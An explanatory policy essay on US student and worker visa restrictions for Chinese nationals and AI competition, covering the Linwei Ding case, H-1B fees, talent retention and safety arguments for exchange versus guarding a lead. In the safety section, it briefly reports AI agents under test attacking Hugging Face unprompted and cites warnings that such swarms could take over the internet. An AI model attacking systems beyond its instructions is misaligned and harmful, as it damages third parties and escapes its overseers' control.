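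In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Officials described the theft as "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China" in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) that Ding had stolen "on behalf of the Chinese government".

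The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts on 20 August. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria found too little evidence of that for the period from May 2022 to April 2023. Ding's application to the talent programme, the clearest link to the state, came months after that period. In his ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

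The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, and called his conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage counts restored, and Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

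Rubio's State Department still treats the case as a transfer of technology to China. On 19 October it sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, which it accused of funding Zhisuan, and three firms linked to the incubator. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry said China's AI progress had "nothing to do with" stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

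It is not clear that Chinese AI gained anything from the theft. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers told the jury he never did what he supposedly intended to do with the files. Before sentencing, they described Zhisuan as defunct. Defence lawyers have an interest in making both claims. The case supports the second step of the security argument only in part. It shows that the chance of building a company in China can tempt a well-paid engineer to steal, but the court did not find that the Chinese state directed Ding, and nobody has shown that it coerced him.

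### Whether a visa rule would have stopped Ding

Proclamation 10043 could not have stopped Ding, because Trump signed it ten years after Ding arrived. Ding was a permanent resident by the time he copied the first file, and the order exempts permanent residents. He also didn't need a student visa that Rubio could revoke or an H-1B that an employer would have to pay for.

If the proclamation had existed in 2010, it would have kept him out only if an officer had connected his Chinese university or a past employer with military-civil fusion. News reports of his sentencing do not name the university, so it is unclear from them whether that would have happened. Moore's ban would certainly have kept him out, and Cotton's would have too if his degree was in a STEM subject.

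The Ding case is evidence about company security more than about graduate training. Supporters of those bans can fairly say that he would never have worked at Google without first coming to study, but the theft came twelve years after he arrived, and he took the material from his employer's network. Closer control over which employees can copy chip designs would have addressed the theft directly, without turning away the other students who came in 2010.

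Ding's case also raises a problem for anyone who supports restricting both entry and stay on security grounds. If American training is a strategic asset, the United States should want people who already have it to stay. Because Ding stayed, however, he gained access to secrets he could not have learned at a university. Forcing graduates out early would prevent thefts like his, but it would also send their training to China.

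### Judging people by their university

Critics object that Proclamation 10043 excludes people based on where they studied rather than what they have done. Boston University has lobbied the government through professional associations to reverse the policy.

In a 2020 fact sheet, the White House replied to critics that legitimate students had nothing to fear. But it identified the affected students only by their past employment, study or research at certain Chinese entities. Its reply therefore assumes that a degree from one of those entities makes a student illegitimate, however harmless her work is, which critics dispute.

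Supporters have a better reply based on coercion. An officer who refuses a visa is not convicting anyone of a crime. If the Chinese state can pressure people whatever their character, evidence of Lin's good character offers little reassurance, and her ties to a defence university may be the most useful information the officer has. The university might have relationships with the military that make her easier to reach.

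This reply also applies to graduates of universities that no officer suspects, because the state can put pressure on anyone with family in China. A supporter who relies on coercion alone therefore has no reason to restrict only graduates of the listed defence universities, and will end up close to Moore's position. To defend the narrower rule, the government would need evidence that these graduates transfer technology more often than other Chinese students do, but the fact sheet contains none.

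### Theft without a visa

Critics also point out that China can steal technology without sending anyone to the United States, and that student-visa rules do nothing to stop this. In March 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Zhou Shuai, a Chinese hacker, and his Shanghai company. It accused him of working with another hacker, Yin Kecheng, to acquire and sell data from sensitive American infrastructure networks, according to RTTNews' *US Imposes Sanctions On Chinese Hackers Who Sold Data From Sensitive Networks* (2025).

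The White House replied that visas were only one part of its policy. The 2020 fact sheet assigned hacking and trade-secret theft to the FBI and the China Initiative, a programme the Justice Department ran until 2022. This is a reasonable, if limited, reply, since a government can guard one route while others remain open.

Supporters can add that doctoral students acquire tacit knowledge, which hackers can't get from stolen files. This is probably the best answer to the objection, but it makes the Ding case less useful to them, because Ding took files. They would need evidence that returning graduates bring back skills that China could not otherwise get.

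### The labour-market case for the H-1B fees

The $100,000 fee on workers hired from abroad has a different justification. Trump accused employers of using H-1B workers to replace Americans and hold down wages in the White House order that created the fee, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025). His main target was outsourcing companies, which do IT work for other firms. He cited a study finding that entry-level H-1B workers in technology cost 36% less than regular employees. He also described a software company that won approval for more than 5,000 H-1B workers while announcing over 15,000 layoffs.

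Some of this evidence is old. Trump cited a 2017 study's estimate that, without foreign computer scientists, American ones would have earned 2.6% to 5.1% more in 2001. He also noted that unemployment among recent computer science graduates had reached 6.1%. That figure is more recent, but it does not show that H-1B workers caused the unemployment.

Trump's 2025 order does call abuse of the H-1B programme a national security threat, but the threat it describes is visa fraud by outsourcing companies and the risk that low pay would discourage Americans from careers in science and technology. The order does not mention China or artificial intelligence.

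When Trump extended the fee on 18 September 2026, he offered figures to show that it was working. The Tribune's *Trump extends $100K H-1B fee requirement for another year* reports the main ones from the new proclamation:

- Registrations by large IT outsourcing firms fell from 24,946 to 2,055, a drop of 92%.
- Requests to bring workers in through US consulates fell by nearly 97% between the 2025 and 2027 hiring seasons.
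- Employers made the payment for just over 700 petitions.
- The share of registered workers with at least a US master's degree rose from 45.1% to 66.1% in a year.

These figures show that outsourcing firms changed their behaviour, but they do not isolate the effect of the fee, because the government began favouring higher wages in the lottery at about the same time, and the administration credited both changes. American graduates did not clearly benefit either. Unemployment among recent graduates went from 5.8% in September 2025 to 5.7% in June 2026, while the share in jobs that do not need a degree rose from 41.8% to 42%.

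News organisations reported passages of the 2026 proclamation on wages, outsourcing, fraud and graduate employment, but none on Chinese AI. India is more affected than China, since workers born in India accounted for 71% of approved H-1B petitions in the 2024 fiscal year and workers born in China about 12%, according to Hindustan Times' *$100,000 H-1B visa fee extended by another year*.

The administration also counted the rising share of workers with American degrees as a success. That is hard to reconcile with the security argument, under which the country should have refused to train a Chinese engineer who now has an American master's degree. It is also hard to reconcile with the proposed $103,265 fee, which companies would have to pay to hire those graduates.

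### The missing question of AI safety

None of the supporters' statements and bills described here addresses whether restrictions might keep alignment practice from Chinese developers. The 2020 fact sheet treats American technical knowledge as a source of strength for a rival and doesn't mention knowledge that might make a rival's systems safer. The Ding case doesn't bear on this question either, since the files he took were about chips and supercomputers.

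Supporters hold that American training teaches more than papers do. They could reply that alignment methods are published anyway, but they would then need a reason to think training matters less for testing and controlling AI systems than for building them.

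## The case for openness

Many opponents of the visa restrictions accept that American training is a strategic asset, but they dispute which country benefits from it. Most Chinese students who earn American doctorates stay in the United States, so opponents conclude that a visa for someone like Lin usually gives the United States a scientist who would otherwise have done research in China.

### How the talent argument works

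Analysts at CSET argued for openness in an essay written early in the Biden administration. They reported that about 85% of Chinese-born graduates of American STEM doctoral programmes stay for at least five years. They wrote that students who come and stay "constitute wins for the United States—and losses for China".

If that rate applied to Lin, she would have at most a 15% chance of returning to China within five years (*p* in the earlier calculation). Refusing her a visa would then slow Chinese AI only if American training made her nearly seven times as useful to it as she would otherwise be. Few doctorates are likely to do that, although more graduates may leave after the fifth year.

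In *The Immigration Advantage in the U.S.-China Strategic Contest for STEM Talent*, Neufeld (2024) of the Institute for Progress calls the United States' ability to recruit from the whole world an "asymmetric advantage". China has a far larger population and has produced more STEM graduates with master's degrees and doctorates than the United States every year since 2006. The United States can't match those numbers by training its own citizens, but it can recruit from abroad. China would struggle to do the same because more people still leave the country than move to it.

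He also cites research showing that immigrant inventors directly produced 23% of American innovative output between 1990 and 2016, or 36% including the help they gave their US-born collaborators. The higher figure is evidence against the claim that foreign workers mainly displace Americans. But it covers only inventors, and Trump's complaint about the H-1B was mostly about entry-level staff at outsourcing companies.

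CSET expects many refused students to go to Australia, Japan or the United Kingdom. Those who meant to pass research to Beijing could still do so from there, so the United States would lose researchers without stopping the transfer of technology. CSET also thinks a student ban would target the wrong people. Almost 90% of American research and development takes place outside universities, and the most serious spies are likely to be senior staff with access to secrets. Linwei Ding, who had access to trade secrets as a Google engineer, fits that description better than a first-year doctoral student does.

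CSET and Neufeld both quote a Chinese state-run think tank, which wrote that American immigration policies had "provided China opportunities to bolster its ranks of high-end talent". Neufeld found the remark in a CSET report from December 2019, so it predates Proclamation 10043. It shows that some Chinese analysts welcomed American restrictions, but it doesn't show that the proclamation led anyone to return to China.

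These analysts would still exclude some applicants. CSET would refuse visas to people closely affiliated with the Chinese military, so it objects more to the breadth of the restrictions than to the idea behind the proclamation. Chodorow (2021), in *Cato Institute on Welcoming Immigrants from China*, reports that Alex Nowrasteh and John Glaser of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also criticised the proclamation as too broad.

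After Rubio announced the visa revocations in 2025, Helen Toner of CSET applied the argument to AI. She said that if you wanted China to win, "the first thing you would do is disrupt the flow of top talent" into the United States.

### Universities, Nvidia and the president

Universities have a more immediate interest, because Chinese students pay tuition and staff laboratories. The American Council on Education (2025) wrote to Rubio on 30 May on behalf of more than 30 higher-education bodies, including NAFSA, the main association for international educators. The council put the economic value of all international students at nearly $44 billion a year and warned that sudden visa revocations would discourage the "overwhelming majority" of students, who had honest intentions.

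The council also reminded Rubio that it had worked closely with the first Trump administration on Proclamation 10043. But it had complaints about the results. According to *Students hit out at US visa refusals* (Zhu, 2021), a report in the state-owned *China Daily*, the council's president, Ted Mitchell, asked the State Department in June 2021 for a briefing on how the order affected students. A Cornell vice-provost had already complained that consular officers were applying the order in an "uneven and unpredictable manner".

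In November 2026, NAFSA's director, Fanta Aw, described "a very intentional attempt by this government to close the doors", Business Today reported. The Department of Homeland Security called NAFSA's enrolment data misleading. That month, Mitchell said some graduate students partway through their degrees were deciding not to return, according to The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%*. Losing them would hurt AI laboratories in particular, because international students make up 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields, according to Brookings.

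Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, is concerned about the supply of researchers. At a company conference in Washington in October 2025, he said several times that half of the world's AI researchers come from China. He wanted immigrants like himself to be able "to stay and build our career" in the United States, Semafor reported. In an interview earlier that month, he argued against tight limits on China's access to American technology and said that about half of AI researchers were *in* China, according to Fortune (2025).

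The two versions of the figure support different policies. The United States can hope to recruit more of the researchers if they merely come from China, but if they already work there, the figure mainly supports selling them chips, which is how Nvidia makes money.

Trump gave other reasons when he offered places to 600,000 Chinese students. "We're going to get along with China," he told reporters on 25 August 2025, during trade talks with Beijing (Bussey, *Trump opens door to 600,000 Chinese students amid Beijing trade talks*, 2025). The next day he said American colleges would struggle without these students (RTHK, *Trump defends plan to admit 600,000 Chinese students*, 2025).

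Only some of these reasons depend on what Lin does after her degree. CSET's and Huang's arguments depend on her staying. Her university has received her tuition and her research by the time she graduates, and Trump's reasons would hold even if every student left right after graduating. His offer of places is therefore compatible with his administration's later proposal to charge for OPT. Together the two policies would admit and train Chinese students, then make it harder for them to stay, which under the talent argument is close to the worst combination available.

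### The discrimination objection

Asian American groups also raise an objection that does not depend on the national interest. The day after Rubio's announcement, the Asian American Scholar Forum (2025) condemned it for targeting students by national origin and field of study. In June the forum and three other groups led a letter from 64 organisations asking Rubio to halt the visa revocation policy. "Blanket suspicion based on national origin has no place in our democracy," the forum's director, Gisela Perez Kusakawa, said in the forum's *Coalition of Over 60 Organizations Calls for Halt of Visa Revocation Policy* (2025).

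The objection that Proclamation 10043 discriminates by nationality is separate from the objection that it discriminates by university. Suppose Lin, who is Chinese, and a Pakistani classmate both graduated from one of the defence-linked Seven Sons universities. They may have taken the same courses and worked in the same laboratory, but the proclamation applies only to Lin.

Opponents also worry about the effect on Americans of Chinese descent. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative after accusations of racial profiling (Axios, 2022). The US-China Education Trust says that restrictions based on nationality give Beijing a propaganda victory.

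The administration answers that its quarrel is with the Chinese government, a point Energy Secretary Chris Wright made while sharing the stage with Huang. Supporters can add that a rule based on Beijing's power over families in China need not express hostility to Chinese people.

This answer to the objection is most plausible for first visas, since governments routinely treat applicants differently by nationality. It is weaker for revocations, which affect people whom the government has already vetted and who may be halfway through a degree. It also requires evidence that family pressure leads to real losses. *US to 'Aggressively Revoke' Visas Held by Chinese Students* (Ambrose, 2025) reports that Maria Zuber, an MIT professor who co-chaired a national roundtable on science and security, told Congress in 2025 that she knew of no significant losses. Zuber is not a neutral witness, because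 MIT recruits these students, but MIT also refuses postdoctoral researchers from the Seven Sons.

The groups usually combine this objection with the talent argument, as Kusakawa's statements do, but the objection does not depend on that argument. If every Chinese graduate went home, the talent argument would fail, while a student who had done nothing wrong would still have the same complaint about losing her visa.

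### Qian Xuesen

Opponents of restrictions often cite Qian Xuesen, a Chinese engineer who earned a master's degree at MIT and a doctorate at Caltech in the 1930s. He became a leading rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and advised the US government during the Second World War.

In 1950, during the anti-communist campaigns of the early Cold War, the US government accused Qian of working for the Chinese communists. He lost his security clearance and spent five years under house arrest. Yao's *The Trump Administration Is Wrong About Chinese International Students* recounts that the government also rejected his application for citizenship. In 1955 it deported him in exchange for about a dozen American prisoners of war, although prosecutors eventually cleared him of espionage, according to a *New York Times* passage reproduced by the UCLA Faculty Association (2025). Qian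 then led China's missile programme. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the navy, later called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did", according to Macmillan's history textbook *The American Promise*.

Qian's case shows how much a country can lose by forcing out someone it has trained. He had applied for US citizenship and might well have stayed if the United States had not deported him to China.

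Qian's case offers much less guidance on whom to admit. He had held his doctorate for more than a decade when officials turned on him. If they had refused him a student visa in the 1930s, he would not have learned rocketry at Caltech, and China might have waited longer for its missiles. A supporter of Riley Moore's bill to ban all Chinese students could cite his case to argue that the government should never have let him in.

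The example therefore suits some debates better than others. A Bush School (2020) paper reasonably used it against an earlier proposal for fixed periods of stay, which could have forced out students late in their training. The Federalist (2025), a conservative magazine, used it against Moore's bill, which it called "a gift for future recruitment" by the Communist Party. That comparison is poor because the bill would mostly stop people before they had any American training.

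Qian was also exceptional, and Yao herself calls his story an extreme example. People remember it because of how it turned out, and they rarely hear about deported engineers who achieved little. In 1955, China had very few people who could run a missile programme. It now has a large AI industry, so one more returning researcher would probably change much less.

### If more graduates go home

The talent argument weakens if fewer Chinese graduates stay in the United States. Chinese universities have improved, and a graduate with an offer from a leading Chinese AI company no longer has to choose between her career and living near her parents. In a 2024 survey, Chinese graduate students in American STEM programmes were roughly split between planning to remain and planning to return, according to ICAS, a Washington think tank that studies US–China relations. Students may not follow through on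 their plans, but the split suggests that older stay rates may be out of date.

Defenders reply that American policy causes some of the change. ICAS reports that departures of scientists sped up by 75% after the China Initiative began in 2018. Chinese employers were also becoming more attractive in those years, so the initiative can't explain the whole increase. The evidence on green cards is better. In one study that Neufeld cites, the stay rate of Chinese graduates fell by more than two percentage points for every year of delay in their applications. At that pace, a five-year delay would lower the stay rate by at least ten points. If Congress shortened the queue, more graduates would presumably stay.

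The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, replies instead that even students who eventually return spend years producing papers, patents and products in American institutions. This is true, so the United States gains from them too. But China doesn't necessarily lose, since Lin would take home the skill she had built up in those years.

The argument would also hold at lower stay rates. If training doubles Lin's skill, as in the earlier example, it holds until her chance of returning reaches one half. But the argument depends on the return rate of the students a measure affects. Graduates of Chinese defence universities may return more often than others. If so, the 85% average stay rate would make the case against Proclamation 10043 look stronger than it is.

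### Researchers who stay but share their work

Researchers who stay in the United States can still have ties to China. Axios notes that Beijing has adapted its research programmes so that scientists based abroad can hold posts in both countries. Townhall's *Nobody’s Calling London* (2020) asked how many researchers stay specifically to steal. Jim Risch, the Idaho Republican who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told colleagues that those who stay have families in China whom the government can threaten.

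Defenders of openness say that theft by students and scholars is rare and that other routes matter more. CSET quotes an estimate by Bill Evanina, a former head of US counterintelligence, that perhaps one in a thousand Chinese STEM students and scholars is a bad actor. A 2021 study for the White House science office, cited by Neufeld, found that China took American trade secrets mainly through cybercrime. It found no evidence that foreign-born STEM workers were more likely than US-born citizens to spy on weapons systems. Such estimates can only draw on known cases, so they may miss careful spies.

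Legal sharing is harder to dismiss. If Lin works in California and writes papers with friends in Beijing, she breaks no law, but some of her skill still reaches Chinese AI. If she passed on a tenth (an invented figure) of what she would have contributed by moving there, and had a 15% chance of returning, China would get 23.5% of her trained contribution on average instead of 15%. Refusing her a visa would then slow Chinese AI if her training made her more than about four times as useful, instead of nearly seven. The talent argument would still hold with that much sharing, but by a smaller margin.

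### A small flow of people and of safety skill

The same stay rates limit what openness can do for AI safety in China. If about 85% of Chinese doctoral graduates remain in the United States, at most 15% can take alignment practice home in the first five years. Universities and analysts who tell Congress that these graduates rarely leave can't also promise that they will bring much safety expertise to Chinese developers.

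Defenders of openness might point to master's students, who leave in much greater numbers. But a one- or two-year course usually involves less research and gives students less time to learn how an experienced team tests a model. Defenders could also say that Lin might help Chinese colleagues with safety work from California. But that would be the same kind of contact that worries Risch, and to reassure him they have to argue that people share little knowledge that way.

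## Safety arguments for exchange and for guarding the lead

People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about how to treat Chinese developers. Some want American experts to help them make their systems safer, because a failure in China could hurt people everywhere. Others want the United States to stay far enough ahead that its companies can slow down and test their systems without losing the lead. Both groups worry that a Chinese company will build a very capable system and lose control of it.

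CSET's analysts count Lin's return home as a loss to the United States, but under the argument for exchange it could be a gain, because she could take alignment practices with her.

### Helping a rival avoid accidents

The argument for exchange begins with the claim that AI accidents cross borders. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. An American hospital would suffer from such an attack whether the agents had escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco or Beijing.

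Misuse can cross borders too. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so people in any country can exploit a weakness in one of them. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Amodei said that a DeepSeek model was the worst Anthropic had tested at withholding information about biological weapons. He didn't think the model was dangerous yet, but he called DeepSeek's engineers talented and urged them to take safety seriously.

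The argument then needs three more premises:

1. Some Chinese developers would run safer systems if they knew how.
2. American experts can teach them something they could not easily work out alone.
3. The teaching reduces the danger by more than it adds to Chinese capabilities.

The first premise is only partly true. Better training in evaluation would not remove the pressure to beat competitors, so a company that knows how to test a model may still release it early. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, described this pressure in a blog post that ChinaTalk translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* in September 2026. He wrote that other companies' models would develop all the same if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

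Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese model has a 4% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and that an exchange programme would cut this to 3% but also bring Chinese development forward by a month. Supporters of exchange have to believe that the reduction in risk outweighs the harm of China gaining a month. Someone who expects China to use powerful AI for conquest will consider that harm much greater than someone who mainly fears accidents will.

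The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, similarly argued in an editorial that excluding China from global AI innovation would "significantly increase" the risk of losing control of AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The newspaper has an interest in making this claim, since the same editorial objects to American limits on Chinese access to technology. But the claim could be true whatever the newspaper's motives, and Amodei accepts part of it. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he wrote that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China".

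### What the United States shared about nuclear weapons

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University (not the Linwei Ding convicted of stealing from Google), studied an earlier version of this problem in his 2024 article "Keep Your Enemies Safer". He asks why the United States helped some nuclear powers protect their weapons against accidents and theft but refused to help others.

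One of the main technologies was the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s. A Soviet weapon without one also endangered Americans, because a rogue officer could have started a war with it.

| Country | Period | What the United States shared | What it withheld |
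|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Early 1960s | The idea behind the coded locks | Detailed designs |
| China | 1990s | Methods of guarding and keeping track of nuclear material | The coded locks |
| Russia | From 1994 | Help with securing nuclear material, and exchanges on warhead safety and security | Sensitive details of warhead design |
| Pakistan | After the attacks of September 2001 | Equipment and training to guard nuclear sites | The coded locks |

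Ding's explanation is based on the complexity of the technology. The first coded locks were simple enough that Soviet engineers could build their own once they understood the idea. American officials and scientists could explain it in speeches and informal conversations, which revealed very little about American weapons.

By the 1990s the locks were far more sophisticated, and engineers built them deep into the warhead. To help another country install one, an American expert would have had to discuss how that country's warhead worked, and probably reveal something about how American warheads worked. Much of the necessary knowledge was also tacit, such as which components fail and which shortcuts are dangerous.

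Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* quotes Ding's conclusion that "robust technical cooperation is crucial to building the trust" scientists need before they share tacit knowledge. Repeated contact lets one side watch how the other works and helps both learn where the sensitive subjects begin, so that they can discuss safety without straying into weapon design. If governments prevent that contact, complex technologies do not spread, even when sharing them would make both sides safer.

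The difference between Russia and China fits this account. American and Russian weapons scientists began working together soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. They built enough trust to discuss the safety of warheads as well as the protection of uranium and plutonium, and their exchanges continued for about a decade.

Chinese scientists were interested too. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for much of this period, recalls that China was "a latecomer in all and eager to learn" about nuclear science, power, and civil nuclear safety and security (Hecker 2026, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*). Laboratories in the two countries began exchanges in 1994, but the Clinton administration would not share the coded locks, partly because it feared China would learn too much about American weapons. The exchanges stopped in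 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

Politics could also explain much of the contrast. In the 1990s Russia was poor, friendlier than usual, and had a lot of poorly guarded plutonium, so Washington had stronger reasons to help it than to help China. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of complexity and politics. They also can't show how many accidents the sharing prevented, because nobody knows how many would have happened without it.

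One important weakness in the comparison with AI is that an American who teaches a Chinese company to train models on human feedback may also be helping it build a better product, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't make the explosion larger.

A safety device can also lead its owner to take more risks. Generals might spread nuclear weapons across more bases once they trust the locks, and a company might give an AI agent access to a power grid once it trusts the tests. A rival that receives such a device gains a safer system but may then use it in more dangerous places.

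The nuclear exchanges also differed from graduate study. They brought together small groups of experienced government scientists, whom each side could vet, for meetings and joint projects rather than a six-year degree. The closest equivalent in AI is a Chinese safety researcher visiting an American laboratory for a few months, probably on a J visa. Ding's cases therefore support such visits more directly than they support Lin's doctorate.

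### Scientists who want more contact

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety have made a similar recommendation. These meetings began in 2023 and bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. After meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants called for visiting researcher programmes, along with conferences and workshops on AI safety. They also named several things that no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to design weapons of mass destruction.

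The statement did not mention American visa rules, but Proclamation 10043 could hinder what it called for. A Chinese safety researcher who once worked at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications could accept an invitation from Russell's university and still be refused a visa.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, tries to connect the two research communities from the Chinese side. It publishes English reports on Chinese safety research and arranges meetings between Chinese and foreign experts. Unlike exchange in the nuclear cases, this work is based on the assumption that foreigners can learn from Chinese researchers too. If that is right, refusing a visa to a visiting Chinese researcher is also a loss to American safety work.

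Ding's point about trust makes recent events discouraging. In the same blog post, Liu wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as bad as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb first. Readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him. ChinaTalk observes that Chinese AI researchers, who know their American counterparts better than almost anyone else in China does, are starting to believe the Americans are acting out of hostility to China. A few hundred posts are not a survey of Chinese researchers, but if many of them do think this way, they will be less interested in American advice on safety, however easy it is to get a visa.

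### Using a lead to buy time

The argument for guarding the lead also has several premises:

1. The country in front can delay a model, or spend more of its computing power on tests, without falling behind.
2. Researchers can use that time to make AI much safer.
3. The leading companies would actually use the time this way.
4. Leaks of methods or model weights let rivals catch up, which uses up the time.

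Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without paying to train it. Stolen methods can also help a rival catch up. Suppose an American company is twelve months ahead and plans to spend eight of them on safety work. If a rival then steals methods that save it six months, the lead falls to six months, and the company must shorten its safety work or let the rival overtake it.

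Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an influential early version of the safety argument for guarding the US lead in "Situational Awareness", an essay he published in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. He thought AI as capable as human experts might arrive by 2027 and could then speed up AI research. He argued that a lead of one or two years would give the US time to deal with the dangers of that period, while a lead of one or two months would force the US and China into an all-out race. He also thought American companies guarded their methods so badly that the US would lose its lead long before it needed it.

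Amodei makes much the same argument for more time. He writes that nobody would have known what to do with a pause in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous models behave. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

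Amodei is much less willing to give China the same benefit of the doubt. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his claim that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He adds that even if the projects avoided those risks, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

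Someone who favours exchange could accept Amodei's first claim, that Chinese projects will run alignment risks, and argue that this makes it more urgent to teach their engineers to test for those risks. Amodei's case for guarding the lead therefore depends heavily on his second claim, about military power, which would still worry him if Chinese models were perfectly safe.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to everyone else. Countries that met its standards could join, and he hopes the whole world eventually would.

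The present lead may be too short for what he wants to do with it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that China is about six or seven months behind, well short of a year or two. It also estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. On those figures, China's ability to follow that work cuts the possible US lead by about half.

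The same article gives a reason to think that slowing down would reduce the American lead less than Amodei's rule implies. Chinese companies learn partly by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. If American companies held back their new models for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait for those answers too. Both sides might then slow down without an agreement.

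Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, doubts that a lead would bring safety. He points out that countries can lead in different things, such as benchmark scores, factory robots or cyber defence, and that Amodei does not say which of these would let China dominate anyone. Bauschard also warns that if the American lead grew, China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. In that case, a bigger lead would give researchers more time to work on alignment but also raise the risk of war.

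A large lead could also make it harder to negotiate a slowdown. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He therefore thinks the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

The third premise is the hardest for outsiders to check. A company with a comfortable lead could use it to work on safety or to release more products. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has committed to this. The evaluators' reports would show whether a company was keeping its promises, but they could not by themselves make it use a lead for tests.

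### What a guarded lead would mean for Lin

None of this settles whether the consulate should give Lin a visa. Aschenbrenner's remedies apply mostly to people who already work at AI companies. He wanted strict vetting, security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. A first-year doctoral student has no access to the weights of a leading model, so those measures would not affect her until a company hired her.

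Amodei's proposals on China focus on hardware and access to models. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, crack down on smuggling, and limit remote use of data centres abroad. He also wants to stop unauthorised distillation and keep the lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. If he is right, visa restrictions can do much less than export controls to protect the lead.

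People can still carry methods across borders. ChinaTalk lists spies, stolen weights, published blog posts and conversations at San Francisco house parties among the ways American ideas reach Chinese companies. Visa rules would not affect the blog posts, and they could reduce the conversations only by keeping out people who would have worked for American companies and perhaps extended the lead.

This gives people who want to guard the lead a strong reason to dislike stay measures. If a fee drives Lin out after three years at Anthropic, Lin may take the company's training methods to a Chinese competitor without stealing a file. Aschenbrenner wanted to make it harder for such people to leave, and charging them to stay does nearly the opposite. As in the talent argument, what people who want to guard the lead think of entry measures should depend on whether Lin would stay.

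### Slowing AI by admitting fewer researchers

A third view would treat Lin's contribution to American AI as a drawback, because more researchers speed up American companies, Chinese companies then hurry to keep up, and both have less time for safety. On this view, it would be better to admit fewer capabilities researchers even if all of them would have stayed.

Prominent defenders of this argument are hard to find. No major safety organisation appears to have called for fewer student visas as a way of slowing American AI. Amodei wants slower progress, but through outside evaluators, common standards, and agreements between companies and governments. His follow-up essay, reviewed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), proposes a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. Other researchers want an international agreement to stop the development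 of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They accept giving up the American lead, but they rely on a treaty that binds both countries.

There are good reasons to choose those methods over visa restrictions. For someone who wants both slower AI and a secure American lead, refusing a visa can serve one goal at the expense of the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lin would make American models arrive one day sooner if she came and stayed, and Chinese models half a day sooner if she never left China. Refusing her a visa would delay the most advanced models by a day, but it would shorten the American lead by a day and a half.

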